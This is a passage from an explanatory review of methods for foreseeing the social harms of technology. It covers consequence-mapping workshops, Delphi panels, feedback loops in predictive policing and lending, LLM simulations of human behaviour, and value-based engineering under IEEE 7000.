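The school might start with the question, "What if every pupil can ask a chatbot for homework help at any hour?" Four of the resulting chains could look like this.

| First-order effect | Second-order effect | Third-order effect | Early sign |
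|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils ask the chatbot for help instead of a teacher | Teachers no longer hear which topics confuse the class | Lessons move on too soon, and pupils who dislike the chatbot fall behind | Fewer questions in lessons |
| Homework marks rise | Teachers stop trusting homework and rely on timed tests | Pupils who panic under time pressure get worse grades | A growing gap between homework and test marks |
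| Fewer pupils attend the after-school homework club | The school closes the club to save money | Parents who used it as childcare work shorter hours and lose pay | Falling attendance at the club |
| Some pupils tell the chatbot about trouble at home | The school holds written records of family problems and has to decide when to act on them | Pupils hear that the school has contacted someone's parents, and stop confiding in staff as well | More late-night conversations that have nothing to do with homework |

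The rule about direct causes improves the third chain. If someone had written "parents lose pay" in the first ring, the others would have objected that a chatbot doesn't cut anyone's wages. The group would then have had to find the missing step, the closure of the club. That step is also the easiest to prevent, because the school can promise to keep the club open before it buys the chatbot.

Chains can also affect each other. If teachers rely more on tests, they will again see which topics confuse the class, so the second chain weakens the first. Other effects feed back into their own causes. Pupils who fall behind might turn to the chatbot for help, leaving teachers with even fewer questions in class. A diagram on paper can show this loop but not whether its effect will grow or fade.

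Epp and colleagues report that their workshops produced varied and surprising ideas. A group of materials scientists planning textiles that could store information realised that second-hand clothes might reveal secrets about their previous owner. But only five participants in the four workshops were not authors of the paper, and nobody compared the results with those of an ordinary discussion.

### The Delphi method

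The Delphi method collects experts' judgements anonymously, in several rounds, because a group meeting in person may defer to its most senior member. A facilitator sends out a questionnaire, summarises the answers and returns the summary to the experts, who can then revise their views. The rounds continue until the experts approach a consensus.

For example, the school could ask seven people who know about school finances how likely it is that the homework club will close within two years. Their first answers, in per cent, are 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80, with a median of 20. The expert who answered 80 explains anonymously that two nearby schools closed their clubs within a year of buying a chatbot. The others did not know this. In the second round the answers are 15, 20, 30, 40, 40, 60 and 75, and the median rises to 40. The school can check this forecast after two years.

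But experts can agree and still be wrong. If all seven experts admire the chatbot, further rounds may only make them more confident. *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) cites earlier research showing that experts tend to be too optimistic about technology in their own field. A Delphi study also needs a panel, a facilitator and plenty of time, so Epp and colleagues considered it too burdensome for most design teams.

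### Two surveys of the available methods

A large literature covers formal methods for thinking about consequences, and computer scientists who say they have no such method are overlooking it. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) counted 23 variations of scenario technique in eight categories. Two surveys from 2025 show what has become available since and how computing researchers use it.

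Diefenbach and colleagues searched for methods that could reveal harmful ethical or social effects of new technology. They found about 150 sources and narrowed them down to 40 methods in five clusters. Nine are forms of technology assessment, seven are forms of scenario planning, and three combine several approaches. Two others, the Delphi method and prediction markets, gather predictions from many people. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price indicates how likely they think the event is.

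The largest cluster, with 19 methods, is speculative and critical design. Its practitioners create stories, objects or experiences from an imagined future to make people discuss whether they want that future. Some write fiction, some have participants act out the future or enter it in virtual reality, and others invent characters who would misuse the product. For example, a designer could write a letter, dated five years ahead, in which the school tells parents that it has passed their child's late-night chatbot conversations to a social worker. Parents could say what they found wrong with the letter without knowing how a chatbot works.

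Of the 40 methods, 35 use only qualitative data such as stories and opinions, three use only numbers, and two use both. Diefenbach and colleagues write that 16 methods require high resources, 12 medium and ten low, but these figures add up to only 38, and their list of methods contains 17 high and 11 low. On either count, more methods require high resources than low. Nine of the 11 low-resource methods on the list belong to speculative design, while eight of the nine forms of technology assessment require high resources. A small team can therefore easily use speculative design to provoke a discussion, but would struggle to carry out a systematic technology assessment.

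Barnett and colleagues examined how computing researchers use scenarios. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, for work published between January 2015 and January 2025. They screened 555 records, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and kept 59 papers. About two papers a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, compared with 15 in 2024. Twenty of the 21 papers mainly about AI date from 2022 or later.

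The most common purpose was to learn what stakeholders need and value, which was the aim in 22 papers. In another 12 the aim was to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, in ten to provoke ethical reflection, and in five to explore reactions to novel devices. Anticipating threats and risks was the main aim in only ten papers. One of these ten quotes a practitioner whose clients hated how abstract ethics tools were, and who asked after trying scenarios, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?"

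Barnett and colleagues also rated how much influence participants had. In 21 papers, researchers only consulted people, for instance by asking them to rank or comment on scenarios, and experts wrote all the scenarios in 19 of these. In another 13 papers, participants could change the scenarios, which others had usually drafted. In 17, they helped to create the scenarios but had less power than the researchers. Participants controlled the process and its outcome in only five papers, and in the remaining three the researchers did everything themselves.

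So a shortage of methods can't be the main problem, although a shortage of convenient ones may be part of it. Methods can also be hard to find, because the 59 papers used six names for much the same thing. The most common reason for rejecting an abstract was that it used "scenario" in another sense, such as the conditions in which engineers test a self-driving car. A computer scientist searching for scenario methods could easily give up.

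Builders don't necessarily use even the methods that are cheap and easy to find. The low-cost methods in the survey include the Tarot Cards of Tech, which none of Do and colleagues' interviewees reported using. Moesgen's *Future Ripples Method* offers a free online template for the workshop, but the template's page shows only 315 uses from about 4,000 views, and some of those uses may be by students or curious people. Diefenbach and colleagues suspect that the right people may not recognise the problem, or may have commercial reasons to ignore it. They nevertheless sketch a new method to add to the 40 existing ones, a playful exercise named after the prophetess Cassandra that uses cards and a colour-coded diagram.

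Neither survey compares methods by whether the harms they identified occurred. Few of the methods would make that comparison easy, because only the two in the prediction cluster focus on a specific outcome, and both take a lot of resources to run.

### Workshops on touch at a distance

In *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026), Wu, Yu and colleagues applied Future Ripples to mediated social touch, which is technology that records a touch, such as a hug or a therapist's guiding hand, and reproduces it on someone else's body, perhaps years later. They ran three workshops with 24 people in total. The first involved six potential users, and the second six specialists in biomedicine, law, psychology, ethics, dance and design. The third divided 12 researchers who work on touch technology into three groups.

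The groups explored five "What if" questions about medical care, long-distance relationships, learning a skill, remembering the dead and working remotely. Some of the consequences they imagined were several steps removed from the device. If anyone could download the movements of a master violinist or craftsman, lessons would become cheaper, but the communities where people learn from one another might disappear. If people could send a recorded hug, some would do so to avoid company, and might eventually find real touch unpleasant.

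Wu and colleagues grouped the results into four themes: new services, the use of touch data to train AI, harassment and consent, and changes in how people touch each other. They used these themes to identify three challenges specific to the technology: passing on skills without destroying apprenticeship, establishing consent, and limiting how long a recorded touch persists. Participants had many ideas for preventing harassment, such as delaying a recorded touch so that a platform could check it first, but far fewer about persistence.

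The wording of the question affected what people imagined. The first group started by asking what would happen if hospitals no longer existed, and its discussion soon strayed from the topic of touch. The facilitators had to rewrite the question to mention the technology.

The mix of participants probably mattered too. The specialists in the second workshop were more critical than the touch researchers, who gave opportunities and threats about equal attention. One specialist pointed out that people pat a friend on the back without asking, so a system that required permission for every touch would lose something. Earlier research with touch experts had mostly treated consent as a matter of settings and regulation. But the workshops also differed in their questions and timetables, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of who took part.

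Tim Moesgen, who co-wrote the paper, also helped design Future Ripples, so the paper is not an independent test of the method. Few people own a device that can send a hug, so it may take many years to find out whether any of the predicted harms occur.

### Vivid stories and their probability

A good scenario can seem much more likely than it is. Epp and colleagues argue that linking each consequence to a cause makes the resulting futures more plausible. By this they mean that the events could happen, but readers may take a convincing chain of causes as evidence that the events will happen. Each added step makes the whole story less probable. If each of the three steps in the story about the homework club has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the probability that all three occur is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy"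 for the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains.

Teams can partly protect themselves by estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the estimates. Similar arithmetic shows why they should write several scenarios. If each of the school's four chains had a 34 per cent chance of occurring in full, and the chains were independent, the probability of at least one doing so would be about 81 per cent (1 − 0.66⁴). The school would then have good reason to expect at least one, even though each is unlikely on its own. Real chains are seldom independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

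Advice on how gloomy a scenario should be is contradictory. GO-Science warns against extremes, because most futures will mix good and bad. Diefenbach and colleagues recommend focusing on dystopian outcomes, which can counteract optimism and give people a sense of urgency. They also recommend rating each effect afterwards for plausibility, probability and severity, perhaps by anonymous vote. Rating the effects as a separate step makes sense, because frightening stories may help people notice a harm but are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

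### Whose futures, and whose blind spots

The choice of scenarios is also political. Barnett and colleagues quote the scholar Cynthia Selin, who wrote that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when the people writing them aim to be objective. If the chatbot's vendor organised the school's exercise, it might build the four futures on how fast pupils adopt the product and how much its price falls, and job losses among support staff might never come up. A teachers' union would probably choose staffing first, even if both followed the procedure correctly.

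No procedure can remove this influence, but a team can record who chose the driving forces and why, then let another group choose different ones. In some projects, a community has set the agenda itself. Barnett and colleagues describe how members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their surroundings together and discussed what green energy technology they wanted there.

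Participants also have blind spots. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research showing that developers of AI systems tend to be too positive about them, even when the systems perform relatively poorly. A workshop of like-minded developers may reinforce this optimism.

Language models can write large numbers of scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, developed a way to examine the likely effects of regulation with these models, and *Co-Creating the Future with AI* used generative AI to involve more people in a Swedish city's planning for recycling. These uses make scenarios easier to write and discuss, but a model may still omit the same people its users would, particularly if nobody asks it to consider them.

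Kieslich and colleagues instead asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot that led to a good or bad effect. The researchers set a minimum length of 1,000 characters, banned the use of AI and disabled copying and pasting. Participants also explained why the effect mattered to them, which revealed the values behind their hopes and fears. The stories covered a wide range of effects, including some that may matter only to small groups, and varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. A related study, *Anticipating impacts*, compared what news consumers, technology developers and content creators expected from generative AI in journalism.

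This method reaches far more people than a workshop, but it doesn't solve the problem of vivid stories. Kieslich and colleagues asked for stories that were creative as well as plausible and promised a two-dollar bonus for the best tenth, which gave participants a reason to make their stories striking. They also note that people on low incomes and members of ethnic minorities, who may suffer most from AI, are among the least likely to engage with it and are rarely included in debates about its effects.

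A survey of a technology's users can also miss its indirect stakeholders. A mother who loses pay when the homework club closes may never have used the chatbot, so the survey wouldn't reach her.

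## Simulating how a system and society change each other

In a feedback loop, such as the one between struggling pupils and the school's chatbot, a system's output changes the behaviour or data that later become its input. Finding out whether the loop's effect grows or fades requires quantifying each step.

Computer science has formal tools for simulating how a system and society change each other. These tools cover far fewer harms than a scenario can, but other people can check their results.

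### Why past data hide feedback

Developers usually test a predictive model by training it on some past records and counting how often it predicts the rest correctly. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that this test shows little about what will happen when an organisation acts on the predictions. The test can't capture how people might react to the model.

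The records also reflect earlier decisions. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. If the bank has always refused people from one district, a model can score well on its records without being tested on anyone from that district. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that testing a lending model on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

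Even an accurate risk score can have effects that no test on old records would reveal. In 2011 Kentucky told judges to give more weight to a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges became more lenient overall. But among defendants with low scores, white defendants gained 30 per cent more from this than Black defendants, and among those with moderate scores, they gained 62 per cent more. Before the change, the difference between the two groups was negligible. The difference arose from how judges used the score.

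### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that tells police where to patrol. In the simplest version, an officer visits one of two districts each day and records only the crime found there. The district is chosen at random, in proportion to the crime recorded so far, so a district with 60 per cent of the records has a 60 per cent chance of being visited that day.

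Suppose the districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 records from district A and 40 from district B. If visits are divided in proportion to these records and each visit is equally likely to produce a new one, on average 60 of the next 100 records come from A. A would then have 120 of 200 records, still 60 per cent. Its expected share stays at 60 per cent however long this continues, although the correct figure is 50.

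Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, each time putting it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on luck in the early draws. That value follows a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, so it averages 60 per cent and falls between about 50 and 70 per cent in 19 cases out of 20. Two cities with identical crime and records could therefore end up with different policing.

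The loop is much stronger if every patrol goes to the district with more records. The next 100 records then all come from district A, which brings its total to 160 of 200, or 80 per cent. After 800 more, it has 960 of 1,000, or 96 per cent.

Patrols can also become far more unequal than crime. Suppose the officer again chooses at random, and a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only about 52 per cent of the crime. Visits to B produce slightly more records, which lead to more visits.

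However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. By a rough calculation, if A starts with 60 of the 100 records, B would draw level after about 7,000 records and would need more than 100 trillion to reach a 90 per cent share. The proof shows the loop's eventual direction, but it would be a poor forecast for next year, when the old bias towards A would matter far more.

Predictive policing software that deletes old records is quicker to send every patrol to one district, because recent records, which depend on recent patrols, count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from the two districts of Oakland, California, that had the most police records, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of deletion per round. Based on estimates of drug use, the district with more records should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

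Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the police patrol. If these reports had the same weight as crimes discovered by officers, the model's formula would give the busier district about 60 per cent of patrols, much closer to the correct share.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover there and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. If crime is equal in the two districts, 100 patrols then add the same number of records from each on average, because a tenth of 90 equals nine tenths of 10. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the uncorrected results varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right shares.

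The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate in both districts. If they search people more aggressively in district A, A's records will still be inflated. The model also counts only patrols, not what happens to the people the police meet. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a Chicago policing list that prioritized people who had more contact with the police, which led to more contact. One man with no criminal record was put on the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting, and immigration agents later raided his home and detained him. An urn model could have predicted that the list would reinforce itself, but not that immigration agents would act on it.

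### When retraining settles down

Policing is one case of a more general problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting from 1928 and to a later paper by Merton.

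In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model. They write θ for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once that model is in use. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about one case, Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

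PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to them and repeat. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. That is, θ* is stable if it minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ when Z is drawn from D(θ*).

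Retraining is certain to settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or data change. In words, retraining settles if people react weakly enough to a change in the model, compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the best model.

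Without this condition, retraining can go on forever. Imagine a traffic app whose users all follow its advice. If it predicts that a road will be clear, everyone takes that road and it jams. After the developers retrain the app, it predicts a jam, so everyone avoids the road and it stays clear. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when a small change in the model causes a sudden jump in the data.

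### A stable model that does harm

Stability is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns only the fit between predictions and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, applied to loans, shows why this matters. The default rates below are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

A bank lends to two equally large groups. When it charges everyone the same interest, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second default. It then starts to set interest by predicted risk. For every four percentage points by which a group's predicted default rate exceeds 50 per cent, higher interest adds one point to its actual default rate. Predictions below 50 per cent lower the actual default rate in the same way. This corresponds to ε = 0.25.

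| Model | Predicted defaults, first and second group | Actual defaults once the bank uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% |
| Second | 75% and 25% | 76.25% and 23.75% |
| Third | 76.25% and 23.75% | 76.56% and 23.44% |
| Stable | 76.67% and 23.33% | 76.67% and 23.33% |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, so the bank's data scientists would have no reason to change it. But nearly seven in 100 borrowers in the first group now default only because the bank expected their group to. The gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 53.

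Minimising performative risk would make things worse. The model with the lowest risk in this example predicts default rates of 90 and 10 per cent, which produce actual rates of 80 and 20 per cent. It estimates each group's rate less accurately, but its average squared error for individual borrowers is smaller (0.170 compared with 0.179) because individual outcomes are now easier to predict, partly because more of the first group default and partly because more of the second repay. To prevent this, somebody would have to recognise the harm to the first group, and the bank would have to include it in the quantity the model is trained to minimise.

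The theory is also hard to apply in practice because builders rarely know D(θ) before launch. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their credit-scoring experiment they combined real data with an assumption about how applicants would change details such as their number of credit lines. They also assume that a model always produces the same data, whenever it is deployed. That doesn't hold for the two policing districts, where the effect of a rule depends on the records already collected.

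Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, covers models whose effects change over time and generative models that learn from their own output. A generative model stabilizes over repeated retraining if its earlier output makes up a small enough part of the new training data.

### Giving the simulated people rules

Equations like these treat a population as a whole. An agent-based model instead simulates each person separately, using rules for how people respond to one another, and computes what happens to the group.

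Suppose that 30 pupils attend the school's homework club and three leave for the chatbot. One of the others will leave once three pupils have gone, another once four have gone, another once five have gone, and so on up to 29. Each departure then triggers the next until the club is empty. If the pupil who would have left after four departures waits for five instead, only four pupils leave and the club survives with 26. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots.

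The average pupil is almost the same in both cases, so a survey of attitudes to the club would probably miss the difference. An agent-based model can therefore show that an outcome is fragile without predicting which outcome will occur. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) notes that scarce data and the variety of human behaviour make such models hard to calibrate, which limits their use for prediction.

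Besides listing possible harms, language models can play the people in a simulation, so that nobody has to write rules for their behavior by hand. According to *From Who They Are to How They Act* (2026), such agents can plan and interact according to a description of their character and experiences. The developer of a new ranking tool, for example, could describe thousands of tenants and simulate how they respond to it. Whether this would predict anything depends on how closely the simulated tenants resemble real ones.

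### Comparing simulated people with real ones

The most encouraging evidence comes from short experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with 469 real ones and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from human participants. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), put the correlation at 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

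But the simulations consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because it would be perfect even if every simulated effect were three times too large. The ranking may be enough to choose between two warning messages, but deciding whether a harm is serious enough to delay a launch requires knowing its size.

Newer models have not solved this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real effects using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. For example, a difference of 5 points with a spread of 20 gives a *d* of 0.25. If simulated people answer too much alike and the spread is only 4, the same difference gives a *d* of 1.25.

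Across 25 effects from eight experiments, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed the true effect size (*d*) by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average. Ye and colleagues trained their own model, Chiron, to reproduce the variety of human answers, and its average error was 0.22. Social scientists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so Chiron could still miss a small effect entirely. The general-purpose models also tended to produce effects in comparisons where real people showed no significant effect. They correctly produced none in only two to five of these comparisons, compared with 14 for Chiron.

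LLMs that simulate people's answers realistically may still misjudge how much an intervention would change those answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple regressions did. But their estimates of how much each intervention changed people's answers were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4.

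Showing the models answers from similar people brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. One reason seems to be that simulated people act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among the real participants, but at least 0.39 among those that GPT-4o-mini simulated. Li and Ji used small models that are now out of date, but this error is worrying for anyone predicting harm, because harm depends on what people do.

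Adding personal detail to simulated people may improve their accuracy very little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran the same 19 new studies on the people and their copies. The copies had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for copies based only on demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and those of their copies was about 0.20.

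Errors in simulating individuals sometimes cancel out in a large group. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated groups could cooperate about as much as human groups even though their members behaved differently from real people. But *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) shows that adding more simulated people reduces only the random part of the error.

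Online communities are harder still to simulate, because people respond to one another. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 month-long periods on a real one, Voat. The main network of simulated users was about the right size, but its central core contained 19.6 per cent of them, compared with 5.1 per cent on Voat. Simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as the real ones, while replies were slightly less toxic. A company that tested a new ranking rule on this simulated forum might conclude that the rule reduces toxicity in opening posts, when that toxicity was mostly an artefact of the simulation.

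Larger models will probably improve some of these simulations. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that most simulations of opinions and behaviour improve rapidly with size. Larger models are no better at matching human risk aversion, and forecasts of how people's lives change over several years improve more slowly, which matters because many societal harms involve slow change. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted 78 per cent of the results they tested, but did worse on experiments about ethnicity and social norms, which are common concerns with algorithmic systems.

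### What has to come before the simulation

A simulation can reveal a harm only if its builder has thought of the mechanism, at least in outline. The urn model contains patrols and records, so it can reveal a loop between them. It cannot show that residents of an over-policed district stop calling the police, because it has no residents who decide whether to call. Language-model agents can act in more ways. A simulated tenant might decide not to report a leak for fear of a bad reference, but only if the builder simulates tenants after they move in and gives some of them a leak.

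Whoever builds the simulation also needs data from outside the loop to set its parameters. In Oakland, the estimates of drug use came from public health data. Police records alone could not have shown whether a 60–40 split reflected a real difference in crime or a history of uneven patrols. For a new product, such outside data may not exist. Comparing simulated futures with and without the product doesn't avoid this problem. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a system for running such comparisons, cautions that the differences hold only under the simulation's assumptions.

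People may also change how they respond. In 2012 Instagram restricted searches that led to posts promoting self-harm and eating disorders. Matias and Wright report that the people promoting this content adapted and became more popular. A simulation based on how users searched before the restriction could easily have predicted that it would work.

Builders can partly make up for missing data by running a simulation with many plausible values and looking for results that hold for all of them. If the bank in the loan example doesn't know how strongly interest affects default, it can try values of ε from 0.1 to 0.25. The gap between its two groups of borrowers widens every time, from 40 percentage points to between 44 and 53. The bank would then know before launch that the gap would widen, and could narrow down by how much by varying the interest rate at random for a small number of borrowers.

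## Turning foreseen harms into design requirements

A bank may learn before launch that its new interest rates will widen the gap between two groups of borrowers. It still has to decide what to build differently. Engineers work from requirements, which are statements of what a system must do, and a tester should be able to check whether the system meets them. "The risk score may not raise anyone's interest rate by more than one percentage point" can be tested this way, while "Treat borrowers fairly" is too vague.

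Value-based engineering is a method for turning foreseen harms into requirements that people can check. Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems professor in Vienna, developed it with colleagues while helping to start and draft a standard on ethical system design for IEEE, an engineers' professional association. *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents the method as the approach behind that standard. According to IEEE's *Value Based Design*, it became an international standard in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

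### From a business plan to a requirement

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) explains the steps using a telemedicine start-up. Patients would talk to one of the company's doctors by video, and the doctor would refer them to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly.

The team first describes the system as it would work with a large share of the market. If a few doctors rate one another, little may change, but ratings that steer most of a country's patients could alter how doctors treat their colleagues. The description also covers suppliers, because the start-up planned to use another company's cloud storage and patients would lose trust in the start-up if hackers broke into that storage.

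Next, the team lists everyone the system could affect and recruits people, including critics, to represent them. The start-up's list had 20 entries. Students who might want a sick note on exam day would be direct stakeholders because they would use the service. Young doctors who had not yet earned a good reputation would be indirect stakeholders because they might lose patients to it.

The representatives then answer three questions, each drawn from a theory of ethics. Utilitarianism judges actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, so they list the good and bad consequences they can imagine for each stakeholder. Virtue ethics is about good character, so they consider which virtues might suffer, or which vices might grow, if the technology became widely used. Deontology holds that some duties bind us whatever the consequences, so they identify the values they would want a universal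 law to protect.

The start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. The harms included the risk that doctors who rated one another might become competitive and dishonest, and that patients might lie on a video call to get a sick note.

A specialist called a value expert spent several days sorting the list's 467 entries into 14 core values, mainly by counting how often people had named each one. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that relying on counts can leave out an essential value that few people mention, so the expert also has to use judgement. Senior managers then rank the core values based on the company's mission, the principles they would publicly endorse, and the law, including human rights agreements. They should also consider dropping the product.

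Finally, the team divides each core value into specific qualities and writes requirements for each quality, each with a minimum threshold. For the start-up, one quality of privacy was informed consent, and one requirement was that patients could easily find a way to refuse consent. A threshold might be that nine out of ten test patients find it within 30 seconds. The team works out what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. If failure could endanger someone's life or health, or break the law, the team does a full risk assessment. A register links every requirement to its value and records who approved it.

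Some requirements are not about software. The start-up wanted to give poorer patients equal access to good specialists, so it had to find specialists who would treat them at an affordable price.

### Value sensitive design and product roadmaps

Value-based engineering borrows heavily from value sensitive design, which researchers have been developing since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines value sensitive design as an approach that "accounts for human values in a principled and systematic manner" throughout the design process. Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023) describe its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Roughly, designers work out what a value such as privacy means, study how people experience it, and examine how the technology supports or hinders it. They go back and forth between these investigations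 as the design develops.

Value sensitive design lets designers choose any ethical theory. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that in practice many designers think only about benefits and harms, so they become utilitarians without noticing. Critics also complain that the approach gives no way to distinguish moral values from mere preferences. Value-based engineering prescribes the ethical questions and gives more detailed instructions for turning the answers into requirements. It also ranks conflicting values, whereas value sensitive design aims to balance them.

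Most companies use neither approach. They plan with a product roadmap, a schedule of the features they intend to add over the coming years, based on customers' wishes, competitors' products and new technology. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) cites a survey in which 89 per cent of product managers said they maintained one. A harm will usually reach the roadmap only after customers complain about it or newspapers report it.

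### Seventy-one students and three products

Bednar and Spiekermann compared roadmapping with the three ethical questions in a study of 71 students on a master's course in information systems in Vienna. In the first year, 12 worked alone on an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, and 24 on a talking teddy bear. A year later, the other 35 worked on the telemedicine service in 18 teams, nearly all of them pairs.

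All the students had about six hours of lectures on planning new products and then drew up a roadmap. Several weeks later, after six hours on the ethical theories, they returned to the same product and answered the utilitarian, virtue and deontological questions, in that order. They also suggested changes to the design.

Two coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. They counted an idea as a value idea if it named or implied a value, as encryption implies security. They also counted how many kinds of value each student covered, such as economic, social or environmental. To measure originality, Bednar and Spiekermann used the formula

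originality = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)/k,

where k is the number of a student's ideas and each p is the share of participants who had the same idea. A score of 0.6 therefore means that, on average, 40 per cent of participants shared each idea.

| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Value ideas | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Kinds of value | 2.1 | 4.3 |
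| Originality | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The right-hand column leaves out anything the same student had already mentioned. All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). In *Bridging ethics and technology design*, a dissertation on the same data, Bednar (2023) reports a very large effect size for value ideas (η² = 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The ethical questions produced 3.3 times as many value ideas as the roadmap. The ratio was about five for the courier app and 3.7 for the bear, but only 2.4 for the telemedicine service, the one real business among the three.

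Not one student or team put a possible harm in a roadmap. But they were asked which features the product should have in the roadmap task, and explicitly asked for harms in the utilitarian task. The result shows that people list harms when asked, which is useful to know because ordinary planning doesn't include that question. It cannot show that they need ethical theory to do so. A fairer test would have included a group that simply considered what could go wrong.

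The count of value ideas has a similar problem, because the students had to attach a value to each idea in the ethical task but not in the roadmap. Both tasks asked for product features, and the ethical task's advantage is smaller on this measure. For the courier app and the bear, Bednar found that the ethical questions added about 1.7 times as many new features as the roadmap had contained. The ratio for telemedicine was about 2.5, but those teams used an online form that invited several features for each effect.

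All the students also did the roadmap before the ethical questions. This fixed order could bias the comparison either way, as in the test of *BLIP*, where the catalogue always came last. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that this calls for caution. The students analysed the product three times with the ethical questions but only once with the roadmap.

The students had substantial training in business and computing, so they were reasonable stand-ins for junior product managers. However, they received course credit for the tasks and later took an exam on them, so they had more reason to write long lists than a busy manager would. The test was also not independent, because Spiekermann had helped to create the method.

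Like the tests of catalogues and language models, the study counted ideas without checking whether the harms occurred. This could have been checked for the courier app, which was based on a real delivery company, Foodora. The students analysed the app in the winter of 2017–18, and in 2018 Foodora drew criticism for low hourly pay and harsh policies towards its riders. Bednar and Spiekermann mention the criticism but don't compare it with the students' predictions.

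### What each theory contributes

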